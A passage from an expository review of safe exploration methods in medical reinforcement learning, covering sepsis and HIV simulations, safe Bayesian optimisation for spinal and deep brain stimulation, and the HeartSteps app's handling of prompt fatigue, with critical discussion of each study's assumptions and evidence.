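For their sepsis simulation, Xu and colleagues used the AI Clinician's table of transition probabilities as the true course of the illness and hid it from the learning programs. Each program started with data from 500 simulated patients and then treated 50,000 more, making 20 decisions for each. The budgets ranged from 0.078 to 0.119, and the researchers ran the simulation at least four times with each budget. They compared their method with the optimistic policy on its own and with a method that limits only the running total.

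Regret levelled off at a similar rate under all three methods, and a larger budget brought the new method's regret closer to that of the other two. The new method kept to the per-patient limit "most of the time", while the other two broke it far more often. This supports the main idea, but "most of the time" is weaker than the theoretical guarantee of near-certainty.

It is also unclear how much the budget protected patients. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a budget of 0.1 lets the program lower a patient's chance of survival by up to ten percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe each breach of the limit as a failed treatment or an adverse outcome, but the limit applies to expected results, so a patient can die even when the program stays within it, or survive when it doesn't.

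The number of patients is a more basic problem. A hospital unit with 50 suitable patients a year would need 1,000 years to treat 50,000.

### HIV treatment over 1,000 days

The HIV simulation tracks six concentrations in each patient's body. Every five days for 1,000 days, the program decides whether to give each of two types of drug, a total of 200 decisions. The reward depends on the amount of virus, the patient's immune cells and immune response, and side effects.

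The programs started with 10,000 randomly collected samples and treated 1,000 simulated patients. Of the two comparison methods, epsilon-greedy Q-learning explored at random without a limit, while conservative Q-learning always followed cautious estimates and did not deliberately explore. The table shows each method's highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

| Method | Highest total reward (millions) |
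|---|---|
| Per-patient budget of 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Per-patient budget of 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Per-patient budget of 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Epsilon-greedy Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

Xu and colleagues found that the budget greatly reduced the number of breaches compared with epsilon-greedy Q-learning, with little loss of reward. They also conclude that careful exploration improves on conservative Q-learning, but the differences are too small to be sure, and one of the three budgets gave a lower result. The tightest budget did best, so this comparison does not show that tightening the budget worsens results. It also uses peak results, so it does not show how the worst-treated patients fared.

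The theory does not cover this simulation. The measurements vary continuously, so a patient hardly ever returns to exactly the same state. The program therefore resumes exploring when a patient comes close enough to an earlier state.

### What the guarantee assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that their method keeps to the budget and that its average regret per patient shrinks towards zero. The part of the regret bound that comes from the budget is

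(960 · H³ · S / η) · √(2 · A · L · H · N)

where A is the number of actions and N the number of patients. Halving the budget doubles this part. Four times as many patients also double it, which halves the average per patient.

Tight budgets slow learning because the baseline takes over sooner, so the program needs more patients to complete one course of exploration. In another simulation, of warehouse stock control, regret grew at a steady rate at first because the program had to keep returning to the baseline, and levelled off only as data accumulated.

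As with other long-run guarantees, the constants are enormous. For the sepsis simulation, the full bound is more than a billion times the largest possible loss, and would be even without the part that depends on the budget.

The proof also needs two assumptions that do not suit medicine. One is that patients can get from any state to any other under any policy, on average within half the length of the treatment. Death rules this out, as it does for conventional algorithms. Even without deaths, the sepsis simulation could not meet the condition, because it has 750 states and a patient can pass through at most ten further states in ten decisions.

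The other assumption is that no single action uses more than half the budget, which is five points if the budget is ten points of survival. Withholding vasopressors for four hours from a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing could easily reduce survival by more than that. A hospital could forbid such actions beforehand, but only if it knew which they were.

### Limiting every decision

Another approach limits each decision separately, so good results with earlier patients do not loosen the limit for later ones. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) require every choice to have an expected reward above a fixed threshold, set somewhat below the expected reward of a known baseline treatment.

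Their algorithm explores by mixing the baseline with other choices. In one simulation, the baseline had an expected reward of 2.24 and the threshold was 20% lower. At first, the algorithm could choose a mixture of about 78% baseline and 22% random alternative. As it learned which other choices were safe, it explored around the best of them. It never fell below the threshold in 250 runs, whereas a less strict method that limited only the running total did so early on. However, the algorithm had more regret at the start than the less strict method.

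Blending works if the effect of a mixture is the weighted average of the effects of its parts. That may be roughly true of small changes in dose, but drugs can interact, and some treatments, such as surgery, cannot be given in fractions. A limit on each decision also allows small losses to add up. If each of 20 decisions may lower a patient's chance of survival by one percentage point, the total loss can reach 20 points. A limit on the total loss over the whole treatment would prevent this.

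*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that limits how far the expected result of each patient's whole treatment may fall below the baseline. The program mixes the baseline with an optimistic policy at random, giving the baseline more weight while little is known. This spreads exploration over the whole treatment, so the program does not have to wait for a patient to reach a particular state. The extra regret caused by the limit stops growing after a while, though halving the accepted loss can quadruple that extra regret.

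However, a limit on each patient's expected result can still let a few patients bear the whole loss, as a limit on the running total can. If standard care saves 80% of patients and the limit is 76%, the program may give every patient a one-in-twenty chance of a fatal treatment, and standard care otherwise. Xu and colleagues' budget prevents this because it counts the treatment each patient actually receives.

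### How good is the baseline?

All of these limits depend on knowing how well the baseline works, but doctors' results are often known only on average. Records of standard care can supply that average, but *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that they may contain little information about the alternatives.

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the program learned its baseline from the data it had, not from doctors' practice. At first, those data came from 500 randomly generated sepsis patients, who provide at most 10,000 decisions for 18,750 combinations of state and action, so many combinations would not have appeared. A policy learned from so little data may be much worse than an ordinary doctor, in which case staying close to it would not protect patients. A hospital would also have to require that the program match its doctors' performance. Li and colleagues show that a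 program can extract a baseline from the records of a safe policy, but only if there are enough records.

Updating the baseline helps when standard care is poor, as it was in the newborn trials. An updated baseline would have switched to ECMO once the evidence was strong enough, and each later baby given conventional care would have counted as a loss. But with cautious estimates based on a dozen babies, it would have taken some time to conclude that ECMO was better.

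### When the simulator is wrong

The sepsis simulation reproduces the faults of the patient records it was built from. If a treatment looks good in those records because of luck or confounding, it works in the simulation. A program can therefore keep every simulated patient within the limit on falling below standard care and still recommend a treatment that would harm real patients.

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) offer a similar simulator as a standard test for learning algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses their simulator and states that its results do not test whether treatments work.

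Simulated patients also arrive one at a time, and the program updates its estimates with each outcome before the next patient arrives. In a hospital, several patients may start treatment before anyone knows whether the first has survived. If an experimental dose is harmful, all of them may receive it before the estimates change.

### Newer methods and the lack of patient trials

Recent work has made conservative exploration more efficient, mostly outside medicine. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) let a program learn several related tasks together, which could help small hospitals that treat similar patients. The method still requires a known baseline action and its reward for each task, and they tested it on artificial data and film ratings.

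Wendl and colleagues' method switches to a cautious fallback policy when the safety budget is at risk. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres. In five repetitions, the car learned to perform about twice as well as under the fallback policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car, and researchers could return the car to the start after each attempt, but clinicians have no such simulator or restart for a patient with sepsis.

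Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it at a chosen level of risk. Their guarantee on that risk holds with limited data and does not require a correct model of the problem, which would be valuable in medicine. They tested the method on tasks ranging from answering questions to designing biological molecules.

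No one appears to have reported using such a budget to choose treatment for real patients. Sepsis researchers still generally work from records, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) rules out online evaluation because it would mean testing on live patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns that a limit on expected harm may not be enough when a rare breach would be severe, and suggests forbidding particular actions and leaving clinicians in charge. It considers cautious learning during use more acceptable for low-cost phone messages than for drugs and medical devices, which may need evidence beforehand and close supervision.

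## Spinal cord stimulation: testing settings step by step in one patient

Researchers have tried safe exploration on real patients with spinal cord stimulators. A program tests many settings on one person, and the safety limit applies to each test separately, so good results cannot make up for a painful one. Some limits based on standard care could allow that trade-off.

In epidural spinal cord stimulation, surgeons place an array of electrodes against the outer membrane of the spinal cord. Electric pulses activate nerve circuits below an injury, which can help some paralysed people move. Someone has to set each electrode to positive, negative or off, and choose the amplitude (strength), frequency and width of the pulses. With 16 electrodes, there are about 43 million possible electrode patterns. *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* names differences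 in settings as a major reason published results vary so much.

Finding good settings by hand takes months. *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes the procedure for people with complete spinal cord injuries. Staff spent three clinic sessions looking for the electrode pattern that produced the most movement and muscle activity. At each of the next eight sessions, they programmed 15 combinations of frequency and pulse width for the participant to try at home. Participants used one combination a day and compared it with the previous day's, for up to 120 days of testing. They adjusted the amplitude themselves for comfort, with settings ranging from 2.9 to 16 milliamps.

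Patients differ so much that a program cannot assume a setting comfortable for one will be comfortable for another. Each test also takes session time and tires the patient, who has to try to grip or move, and tired muscles can make a good setting look bad. Some settings are painful or interfere with rehabilitation.

### How the safe range grows

Bayesian optimisation is a method of searching for the best setting when tests are costly and their results are noisy. *Safe* Bayesian optimisation restricts the search to settings that the program has good reason to think are safe. The best-known version, SafeOpt, dates from 2015. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed it into StageOpt, which works as follows:

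1. Clinicians provide at least one setting that they know to be safe, and a minimum safety score, h. The score might be the patient's comfort.
2. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar effects, gives each untested setting a predicted score, μ, and an uncertainty, σ.
3. The program calculates a *lower confidence bound*, μ − βσ, where β sets the degree of caution. It admits a setting to the safe set if this bound is at least h.
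4. It looks for admitted settings whose results could allow it to admit others, and tests the most uncertain of them. It then updates the model and returns to step 3.
5. Once the safe set has stopped growing, the program searches within it for the setting that works best.

SafeOpt alternates between extending the safe set and looking for the best setting. StageOpt extends the safe set first and then looks for the best setting, so a clinic can begin by asking the patient only about comfort and measure movement later. In simulations, StageOpt extended the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

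Both methods normally use a further assumption, that the safety score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between settings. The program then admits a new setting x′ only if there is an admitted setting x for which

(lower bound at x) − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

Sui and colleagues acknowledge that L can be hard to estimate in practice. When it is, they suggest dropping this condition and relying on the model's lower bound alone.

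### An example with one dial

Suppose only the amplitude can change, from 2 mA upwards in steps of 0.5 mA. The patient rates comfort from 0 to 10, and a 5 is just acceptable. Before the first test, the model predicts a 5 at every amplitude with a standard deviation of 2, so its predictions are very uncertain. Ratings also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Clinicians know that 2 mA is safe, and the program uses β = 2.

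After one test, the model's estimates for an amplitude d milliamps away are

prediction = 5 + 0.94 · r · (rating − 5)

uncertainty = √(4 − 3.76 · r²)

r = exp(−d²/8)

Here r measures how informative the test is about the other amplitude. It is 1 at the tested amplitude and falls towards zero further away. The 8 reflects the assumption that comfort changes gradually, over a couple of milliamps. The 0.94 accounts for chance variation in a single rating.

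The patient rates 2 mA as a 9. At 3.5 mA, r is 0.75, so the prediction is 7.8 with an uncertainty of 1.4. The lower bound is 5.1, so the program admits 3.5 mA. At 4 mA, the prediction is 7.3, but the uncertainty is 1.6 and the lower bound is 4.0, so the program does not admit 4 mA yet. The program tests 3.5 mA, which the patient rates as an 8, and then 4.5 mA, which the patient rates as a 6.5. The table shows how the lower bounds change.

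| Amplitude | Lower bound after a 9 at 2 mA | After an 8 at 3.5 mA | After a 6.5 at 4.5 mA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 mA | 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 4 mA | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 4.5 mA | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 mA | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

Three tests have extended the safe range from 2 mA to 4.5 mA. The model predicts an acceptable comfort rating of 6.0 at 5 mA, but the prediction is still too uncertain for the program to test that setting. Because of this caution, the patient would need three more tests at 4.5 mA. If each also produced a rating of 6.5, the lower bound at 5 mA would rise just above 5 and the program could test it.

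The program then searches the safe range for the amplitude that produces the strongest grip. It uses a second model to predict grip strength and tests the amplitude with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + βσ.

### Ten weeks of grip tests

Sui and colleagues used StageOpt with a patient who had tetraplegia (an injury affecting both arms and legs) and a 32-channel electrode array. The patient did 564 therapeutic gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose the electrode pattern for each trial, and the researchers systematically varied the frequency and amplitude within a narrow range.

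This version of StageOpt learned from comparisons, because patients often find it easier to prefer one of two settings than to give each a score. A common model of such answers assumes that the patient prefers setting A to setting B with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(value of B − value of A))

If setting A is better by one unit, the patient prefers it 73% of the time. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, and the program needs many.

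The physicians were confident that StageOpt had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, or five to seven weeks at the average pace. It selected no unsafe patterns. After about 400 trials, the patterns it chose clearly did better than the physicians' best choice.

The safety record for this patient is good, with no unsafe pattern in 564 trials. If the trials were independent, this would suggest that the chance of a trial being unsafe was probably below about one in 200. It is less certain that the program found every safe pattern, because checking would have meant testing patterns it had classified as too risky.

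The comparison with the physicians has a weakness too. Sui and colleagues assume that the patient's condition and response to stimulation do not improve over time, but ten weeks of gripping practice could strengthen a hand. If the physicians' pattern was tested mainly in the early weeks, some of the later advantage may have come from practice. Retesting both patterns on the same day would show whether it did.

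StageOpt's theory is little help in planning the number of trials. The number needed to guarantee a fully extended safe set grows in proportion to the number of reachable settings and with the inverse square of the required precision. If there are 100 reachable settings, and the noise and required precision are both half the standard deviation of the safety scores, the guarantee requires more than 8,000 trials even with β as low as 2.

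### When the model is too confident

SafeOpt and StageOpt keep a patient safe only with high probability, and only if the true score lies within the model's uncertainty bounds. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of lost this guarantee by replacing the theoretically justified β with a convenient value, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

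With a β of 2, each setting has a 2.3% chance of scoring below its lower bound, which is two standard deviations below its predicted score. The program checks many settings after every test, so the chance that at least one scores below its bound can be well above 2.3%. For 100 unrelated settings it would be 90%, but the real figure is lower because neighbouring settings have similar scores.

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial problem with β fixed at 2, and it tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs. They had set the safety limit only slightly below the average score, so a large share of the settings were unsafe. A clinic that starts with a well-chosen range might do better, but it cannot adjust β by trial and error, because the errors would be unsafe tests on the patient.

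A theoretically justified β does not fully solve the problem, because calculating it requires an upper limit on the true response curve's RKHS norm, a measure of the curve's size and roughness. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently have no way to derive this limit from what they usually know about a system. Clinicians are hardly better able to derive it for a patient.

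If comfort in this example can change twice as fast as the model assumes, the first test justifies only half as large an increase in amplitude. The program should then allow nothing above 2.5 mA, but it allows 3.5 mA. A patient whose muscles go into a painful spasm at 3 mA would have one on the second test.

Fiedler and colleagues' method, LoSBO, bases safety on two assumed limits that are easier to discuss: how fast the score can change and how wrong a measurement can be. Suppose that comfort falls by at most two points per milliamp and that a rating is wrong by at most one point. After a 9 at 2 mA, comfort at 3.5 mA must be at least 9 − 1 − 3 = 5, so that amplitude is safe. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among the safe settings, so its errors can waste tests but not make them unsafe. However, a nerve that suddenly starts firing above a certain current would break the first assumption.

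*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes a program that calculates a deliberately high estimate of the RKHS norm from the data, with a statistical guarantee. In a simple comparison, SafeOpt was either too cautious or unsafe, depending on the norm it assumed, while the new program explored the range safely. The first few tests are still the hardest, because the program has hardly any data for estimating the norm.

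### Safe settings that the program cannot reach

Even with a perfect model, the program can reach only settings that are connected to its starting point through other safe settings. Suppose stimulation is comfortable at 20 pulses per second, painful at 40 and comfortable again at 60. A program that starts at 20 will stop before it reaches 40 and will never learn whether 60 works better. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only that the program will find the best setting it can reach. A clinician who knows from experience that 60 is safe can add it as a second starting point.

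The problem gets worse as the number of adjustable quantities increases. SafeOpt works through a list of separate settings, and with ten values for each of 17 quantities that list would have 10¹⁷ entries. If the list includes only a small sample of these, neighbouring entries are so far apart that testing one gives almost no information about the next.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called HdSafeBO. For spinal stimulation, it converts the state of 16 electrodes and the current into a map of the electric field, which a neural network compresses into 16 numbers. Settings that produce similar fields get similar numbers, so the model can still use results from one setting to predict results for another. The program searches only near the best safe setting found so far. It widens the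 search after a series of improvements and narrows it after a series of tests that were unsafe or brought no improvement.

HdSafeBO also uses a much weaker safety rule. It admits a setting if the *upper* confidence bound, rather than the lower one, meets the limit, so it rules out only settings that are very probably unsafe. This lets it jump from one safe region to another. Wei and colleagues set β to 2, so a setting could qualify even if its estimated chance of being safe was only 2.3%. In the example with one dial, the rule would admit every amplitude after the first test, including those about which the program has almost no data, so only the restriction to nearby settings would limit what it tries.

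In a simulation with 1,000 adjustable quantities, SafeOpt could not extend its safe set. HdSafeBO found better settings than five other methods, and 81% of its tests were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for the others. Almost one in five of its tests was still unsafe, which would be unacceptable in a patient.

### A month of tests on leg muscles

Wei and colleagues nevertheless had a much better safety record when they tried HdSafeBO on a paraplegic patient, who was paralysed in the legs. The aim was to activate one muscle group at a time, since a current that moves the whole leg at once is of little use for walking. They measured success as

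selectivity = activity of the target muscle / (1 + total activity of the other muscles)

If the target's activity is 0.6 and the others' activity adds up to 0.5, the selectivity is 0.4. If the others are inactive, the selectivity rises to 0.6.

The patient sat relaxed in a wheelchair while sensors recorded the response of eight muscle groups. The researchers began with 132 tests of settings that therapists commonly use. Over the following month they ran another 504 tests, of which HdSafeBO chose 441 and therapists chose 63. Each test delivered current for only 0.8 seconds, so the 504 tests involved less than seven minutes of stimulation. These tests were much less tiring than the gripping trials, although the patient still had to sit through the sessions.

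Selectivity improved by 0.10 to 0.38 for seven of the eight muscle groups, but not for the right iliopsoas, which lifts the thigh. The patient and therapists rated three of HdSafeBO's 441 choices as unsafe. These caused large leg movements but no pain or injury.

This 0.7% rate of unsafe tests is far below the simulated rate, probably largely because of the therapists. The researchers allowed only electrode patterns consistent with clinical experience, which may have excluded most of the dangerous settings beforehand. They warn that HdSafeBO could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

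The improvements may also be somewhat exaggerated. The highest of several hundred noisy measurements is usually partly luck, and the program ran over three times as many tests as the initial search, which gave it more chances of a lucky result. Better selectivity in a seated patient may help with walking, but it does not show that the patient walks better.

### Deep brain stimulation for tremor

Deep brain stimulation uses electrodes inside the brain, most often to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. Searching for good settings is easier than in spinal cord stimulation because tremor responds quickly and a watch can measure it. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues, 2022) tested a program on 15 patients for whom a clinician had already chosen settings.

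A smartwatch scored the tremor from 0 to 4 at each setting, and patients reported side effects such as tingling or muscle contractions. The program tried to minimise

(tremor score − tremor score without stimulation) + penalty

The penalty was 1 for mild side effects, 4 for moderate ones and 5 for severe ones. A setting that reduced tremor by one point but caused mild tingling therefore scored the same as no stimulation.

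In one phase of the study, a clinician set the highest amplitude the program could use, and the program reached its final setting after an average of 15.1 tests. In the other, safe Bayesian optimisation found each patient's limits itself, up to a fixed maximum of 5 volts, and needed an average of 17.7 tests. Learning the limits took fewer than three extra tests on average, though the number of tests varied much more between patients than when a clinician set the limit.

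The program's best settings and the clinicians' settings gave statistically comparable tremor control. With 15 patients, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed, and both the patients and the examiner knew which setting was in use during the final comparison. But matching an expert's settings in under 20 tests would be useful for people who live far from a specialist clinic.

Later studies have mostly used animals and simulations. In *SAFE-OPT*, Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) taught a program the limits of individual rodents, whose memory suffered when stimulation was too strong. The program found a high amplitude that did no harm, without exceeding any animal's limit, and needed about as many tests as a method with no safety rule. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* reports that a program found an amplitude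 that shortened reaction times in all six rats tested.

Psychiatric treatment will be harder because the effects are often small compared with the noise. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, cite a study in which brain stimulation shortened reaction times by 0.185 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between just two settings would require about 460 tests of each.

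In their simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation became unreliable when the best setting's effect was below 0.3 standard deviations, even though the program could run 1,200 tests. It ran too many of them at the edges of the permitted range, where uncertainty is greatest. Changing the model to avoid the edges made the search reliable for effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations. The edges are also where a patient is most at risk if the safety limit is slightly wrong, but the simulations could not show this because the program was given the true limit.

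### When the patient changes

*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* points out that patients' conditions and needs change over time, which makes repeated comparisons between settings harder to interpret. Such changes can also make an old safety judgement wrong. In SafeOpt and StageOpt, the safe set can only grow, so a setting judged safe in the first week is still in the set in the tenth. If the patient has become more sensitive by then, or is worn out by earlier tests, the program may choose a setting that is no longer comfortable. Retesting a few old settings at the start of each session would help detect these changes but leave fewer tests for new settings.

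The spinal experiments also involved only one patient each. They can show that the program found useful settings for that person, as it is designed to do, but the results may not apply to another patient, who may have a different injury or electrodes in a slightly different place. To find out whether such programs generally do better than clinicians, researchers would need to compare the two in many patients. Since stimulation often works within minutes, each patient could try the program's setting and the clinician's in random order, without knowing which was which.

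## HeartSteps: when too many prompts wear patients out

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. Up to five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion tailored to the user's situation. One unnecessary suggestion does very little harm compared with a wrong dose of vasopressor or a painful electric current. But the harm builds up, because people who get many suggestions respond to them less.

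### Randomising the same person 210 times

An ordinary trial assigns each person to a treatment once. A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each person again at every decision point, usually with "do nothing" as one of the options. Researchers then compare what people did after a prompt with what they did at similar moments without one. Mitra, Kroeger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* that each participant serves as their own control.

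The first HeartSteps trial ran for six weeks with 44 adults. It had five decision points a day, around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) reports that people's step counts had varied most at these times in earlier data, which left the most room for improvement. At each point, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 60%, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018). Some suggestions proposed a walk, and others only a break from sitting. With 210 decision points each, 37 participants provided 7,770 chances to compare sending with not sending.

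The researchers counted steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point. Participants took an average of 253 steps without a suggestion. A suggestion of either kind added 35 steps, or 14%, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Walking suggestions added 59 steps, or 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

The effect declined steeply during the trial, which these averages don't show. At the start, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the step count. If the effect then fell steadily, an average of 59 means it would have reached zero after about four weeks. Mitra and colleagues cite a six-week trial of motivational text messages for students in which the effect also faded.

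The app kept randomising throughout, so researchers could compare moments with and without a suggestion in the same week. The decline therefore does not simply reflect participants walking less as the weeks passed. It is harder to tell whether the suggestions wore people out or the app lost its novelty. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) found signs of fatigue in the trial's data. After many recent suggestions, a new one had less effect, and people also tended to walk less later on. But everyone's count of recent suggestions rose during the first ten days or so, just as the novelty was fading, so the two explanations are hard to separate fully.

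### An experiment that changes what it measures

An exploratory prompt can interrupt the user for nothing, weaken later prompts and contribute to the user deleting the app.

Even a tiny risk that a prompt will lead a user to delete the app adds up over hundreds of prompts. If each prompt carries a 0.2% chance of deletion and there are five decision points a day for 90 days, a program that sends prompts on 80% of occasions would keep 49% of its users, compared with 84% for one that sends them on 20%.

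Prompt fatigue also affects what the program learns, because frequent testing measures the effect of prompts on users who are already tired of them. An effect measured at one rate of prompting can be accurate without showing how well prompts would work at another. To predict that, the program needs some measure of how tired of prompts the user is.

### Keeping a running count of prompts

Liao and colleagues use a variable called *dosage*, which is a count of suggestions in which older ones gradually fade:

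X(t + 1) = 0.95 · X(t) + 1 if the app sent a suggestion since decision point t

X(t + 1) = 0.95 · X(t) if it did not

The count starts at zero. Both kinds of suggestion raise it, but two suggestions between the same two decision points add only 1. The table shows one user's count over four days.

| Day | Suggestions sent | Dosage after each of the five decision points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First, second and fourth | 1.00, 1.95, 1.85, 2.76, 2.62 |
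| 2 | All five | 3.49, 4.32, 5.10, 5.85, 6.55 |
| 3 | None | 6.23, 5.91, 5.62, 5.34, 5.07 |
| 4 | Second only | 4.82, 5.58, 5.30, 5.03, 4.78 |

A day without suggestions lowers the dosage by only 23%, so much of the burden from day 2 remains on day 4. If the app sends a suggestion on every occasion, the dosage approaches 20. If it sends suggestions on a fixed share of occasions, the dosage settles at around 20 times that share.

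Suppose, purely for illustration, that a suggestion adds 100 steps when the dosage is zero, and 5 fewer for each unit of dosage. The results then depend on how often the app sends:

| Share of occasions with a suggestion | Average dosage | Steps added by each suggestion | Steps added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 125 |
| 80% | 16 | 20 | 80 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

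A bandit that maximizes only the steps taken in the next half-hour would send a suggestion whenever doing so adds any steps. In this example, it would send one at every opportunity until the suggestions no longer worked. Sending half as often would gain 125 steps a day.

### Charging each prompt for its later effects

The second HeartSteps trial, which lasted 90 days, enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure. Liao and colleagues designed a learning program for it that makes a deduction for a suggestion's later effects. The program sends with a probability of

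P( immediate effect > η(X) )

The immediate effect is the gain over the next half-hour. The program keeps a range of plausible values for this effect and updates the range every night from that user's data. The deduction η (eta) depends on the current dosage. If η is zero, the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling.

In the example above, suppose the app sends a suggestion half the time. One more suggestion raises the dosage by 1 at the next decision point, by 0.95 at the one after, and by a little less each time after that, for a total of 20 over all later decision points. Each unit of dosage reduces the effect of a later suggestion by 5 steps. Because the app sends only half of those suggestions, the patient loses 20 × 5 × 0.5 = 50 later steps. If the program estimates the immediate effect at 50 steps with a standard deviation of 25, it would send the suggestion with a probability of 98% without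 deducting this loss and 50% after deducting it.

The real program measures the reward as the logarithm of the step count, and it calculates the deduction from a simplified model of the user. In this model, a suggestion can affect the future only through the dosage, while the user's location and other circumstances vary at random. The program works out the best sending rule within the model and then calculates

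η(X) = γ · [ H(X, 0) − H(X, 1) ]

H(X, 1) is the total future reward if the app sends a prompt now, and H(X, 0) is the total if it does not, both excluding the immediate half-hour. γ is the discount factor. To keep the deduction steady when a user has provided little data, the program averages its estimate with one from the first trial.

The discount factor has a large influence. Liao and colleagues tried six values between 0 and 0.95 in simulations, and 0.9 gave the highest total reward in all three rounds. With a factor of 0.9 per decision point, the program looks ahead about ten decision points, or two days, although half of a suggestion's burden remains after nearly three days. In the example, the program would count only about 16 of the 50 steps lost later and would send a suggestion with a probability of 92%. Looking further ahead would capture more of the burden but would also make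 the estimates noisier and slow learning.

The simplified model does not account for users leaving, so it penalizes a suggestion that leads someone to delete the app no more than one that the user ignores.

Liao and colleagues compared their program with an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit on simulated users built from the first trial's data. Their program earned a higher total reward for 29 of the 37 users, and the average improvement corresponds to roughly 7% more steps per half-hour. But the simulation calculated burden with the same dosage formula as the program, an advantage the program might not have with real people. The two methods also handled changes in people's ordinary walking differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the deduction.

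### Why the program never stops sending

The original design kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80%, so the program sometimes sent suggestions with no predicted benefit and sometimes withheld ones that looked useful.

One reason for the 10% minimum is that people's responses change. If the program stopped sending suggestions to somebody who was ill or busy for a fortnight, it would collect no data on whether suggestions had started to work again. The other reason is that the analysis after the trial relies on importance weighting, as the sepsis evaluations did. A suggestion sent with a probability of 1% would get a weight of 100 and could dominate the result, while the 10% minimum limits the weight to 10.

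When Liao and colleagues reported on the HeartSteps pilot, eight people had used the program for between 18 and 75 days. Seven of them took more steps after decision points than in their first week, when they wore only an activity tracker. The average gain across all eight was 125 steps per half-hour, but the pilot had no comparison group, so the gain could reflect the app's other features, its novelty or the season.

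For the eighth participant, the program kept sending prompts with a probability of 20% to 40% even after its estimate of their effect fell below zero, which Liao and colleagues considered too much. Another participant responded very well at first, but the response began to weaken around 10 July, and the probability of sending did not start to fall until 16 July, about 30 decision points later. The deduction worked in the right direction but was too small and too slow.

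Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, describe the rule that the full trial used. If p is the probability that the immediate effect exceeds the deduction, the app sends with a probability of

min{ 0.8, 0.2 + 1.6 · max(p − 0.5, 0) }

When the evidence is evenly balanced (p = 0.5), the app sends a prompt on 20% of occasions, whereas the original design would have sent one on 50%. The rate rises to 60% when p is 0.75 and reaches the 80% limit when p is 0.875. Uncertainty now makes a prompt less likely, which suits a treatment that does harm mainly when patients get too much of it. In the first week with the app, the probability of sending was fixed at 25% while the program gathered data.

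Under the higher minimum, a user who is available at all five daily decision points still gets an average of at least one suggestion a day, or about 90 over three months, even if suggestions never help. The app sends nothing when a suggestion would be unsafe or impossible to send, for example when the phone's sensors indicate that the user may be driving.

A trial can also limit burden by using fewer decision points. In a three-month HeartSteps study of 60 participants, described in a trial listing by Veeva, the app randomises only twice a day whether to send a walking suggestion, with a 50% probability each time. Participants get one suggestion a day on average, but each provides 180 decision points over 90 days, instead of the 450 that five a day would give.

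### Was the personalisation real?

After the second trial, the HeartSteps team examined how the program's forecasts changed over time for each user. For some users, the program predicted that prompts would help on almost every day, while for others the forecast depended on circumstances. These patterns suggested that the program had learned what suited each person, but they can also arise by chance. Each night's estimate builds on all the earlier data, so a few lucky results early on can raise a forecast for weeks.

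Ghosh and colleagues tested this with data from 91 users. They excluded 28 who had too few days of usable data, then flagged anyone whose forecast favoured sending a prompt on at least 90% or at most 10% of days. They flagged 18 of the remaining 63 users. The program had almost always favoured sending for 17 of them, and almost never for the other.

The researchers then reran the program 500 times for each user in a simulated version of the trial. They kept the user's circumstances and the random variation in their steps, but set the immediate effect of a suggestion to zero. Because there was nothing to learn, any apparent personalisation had to come from chance.

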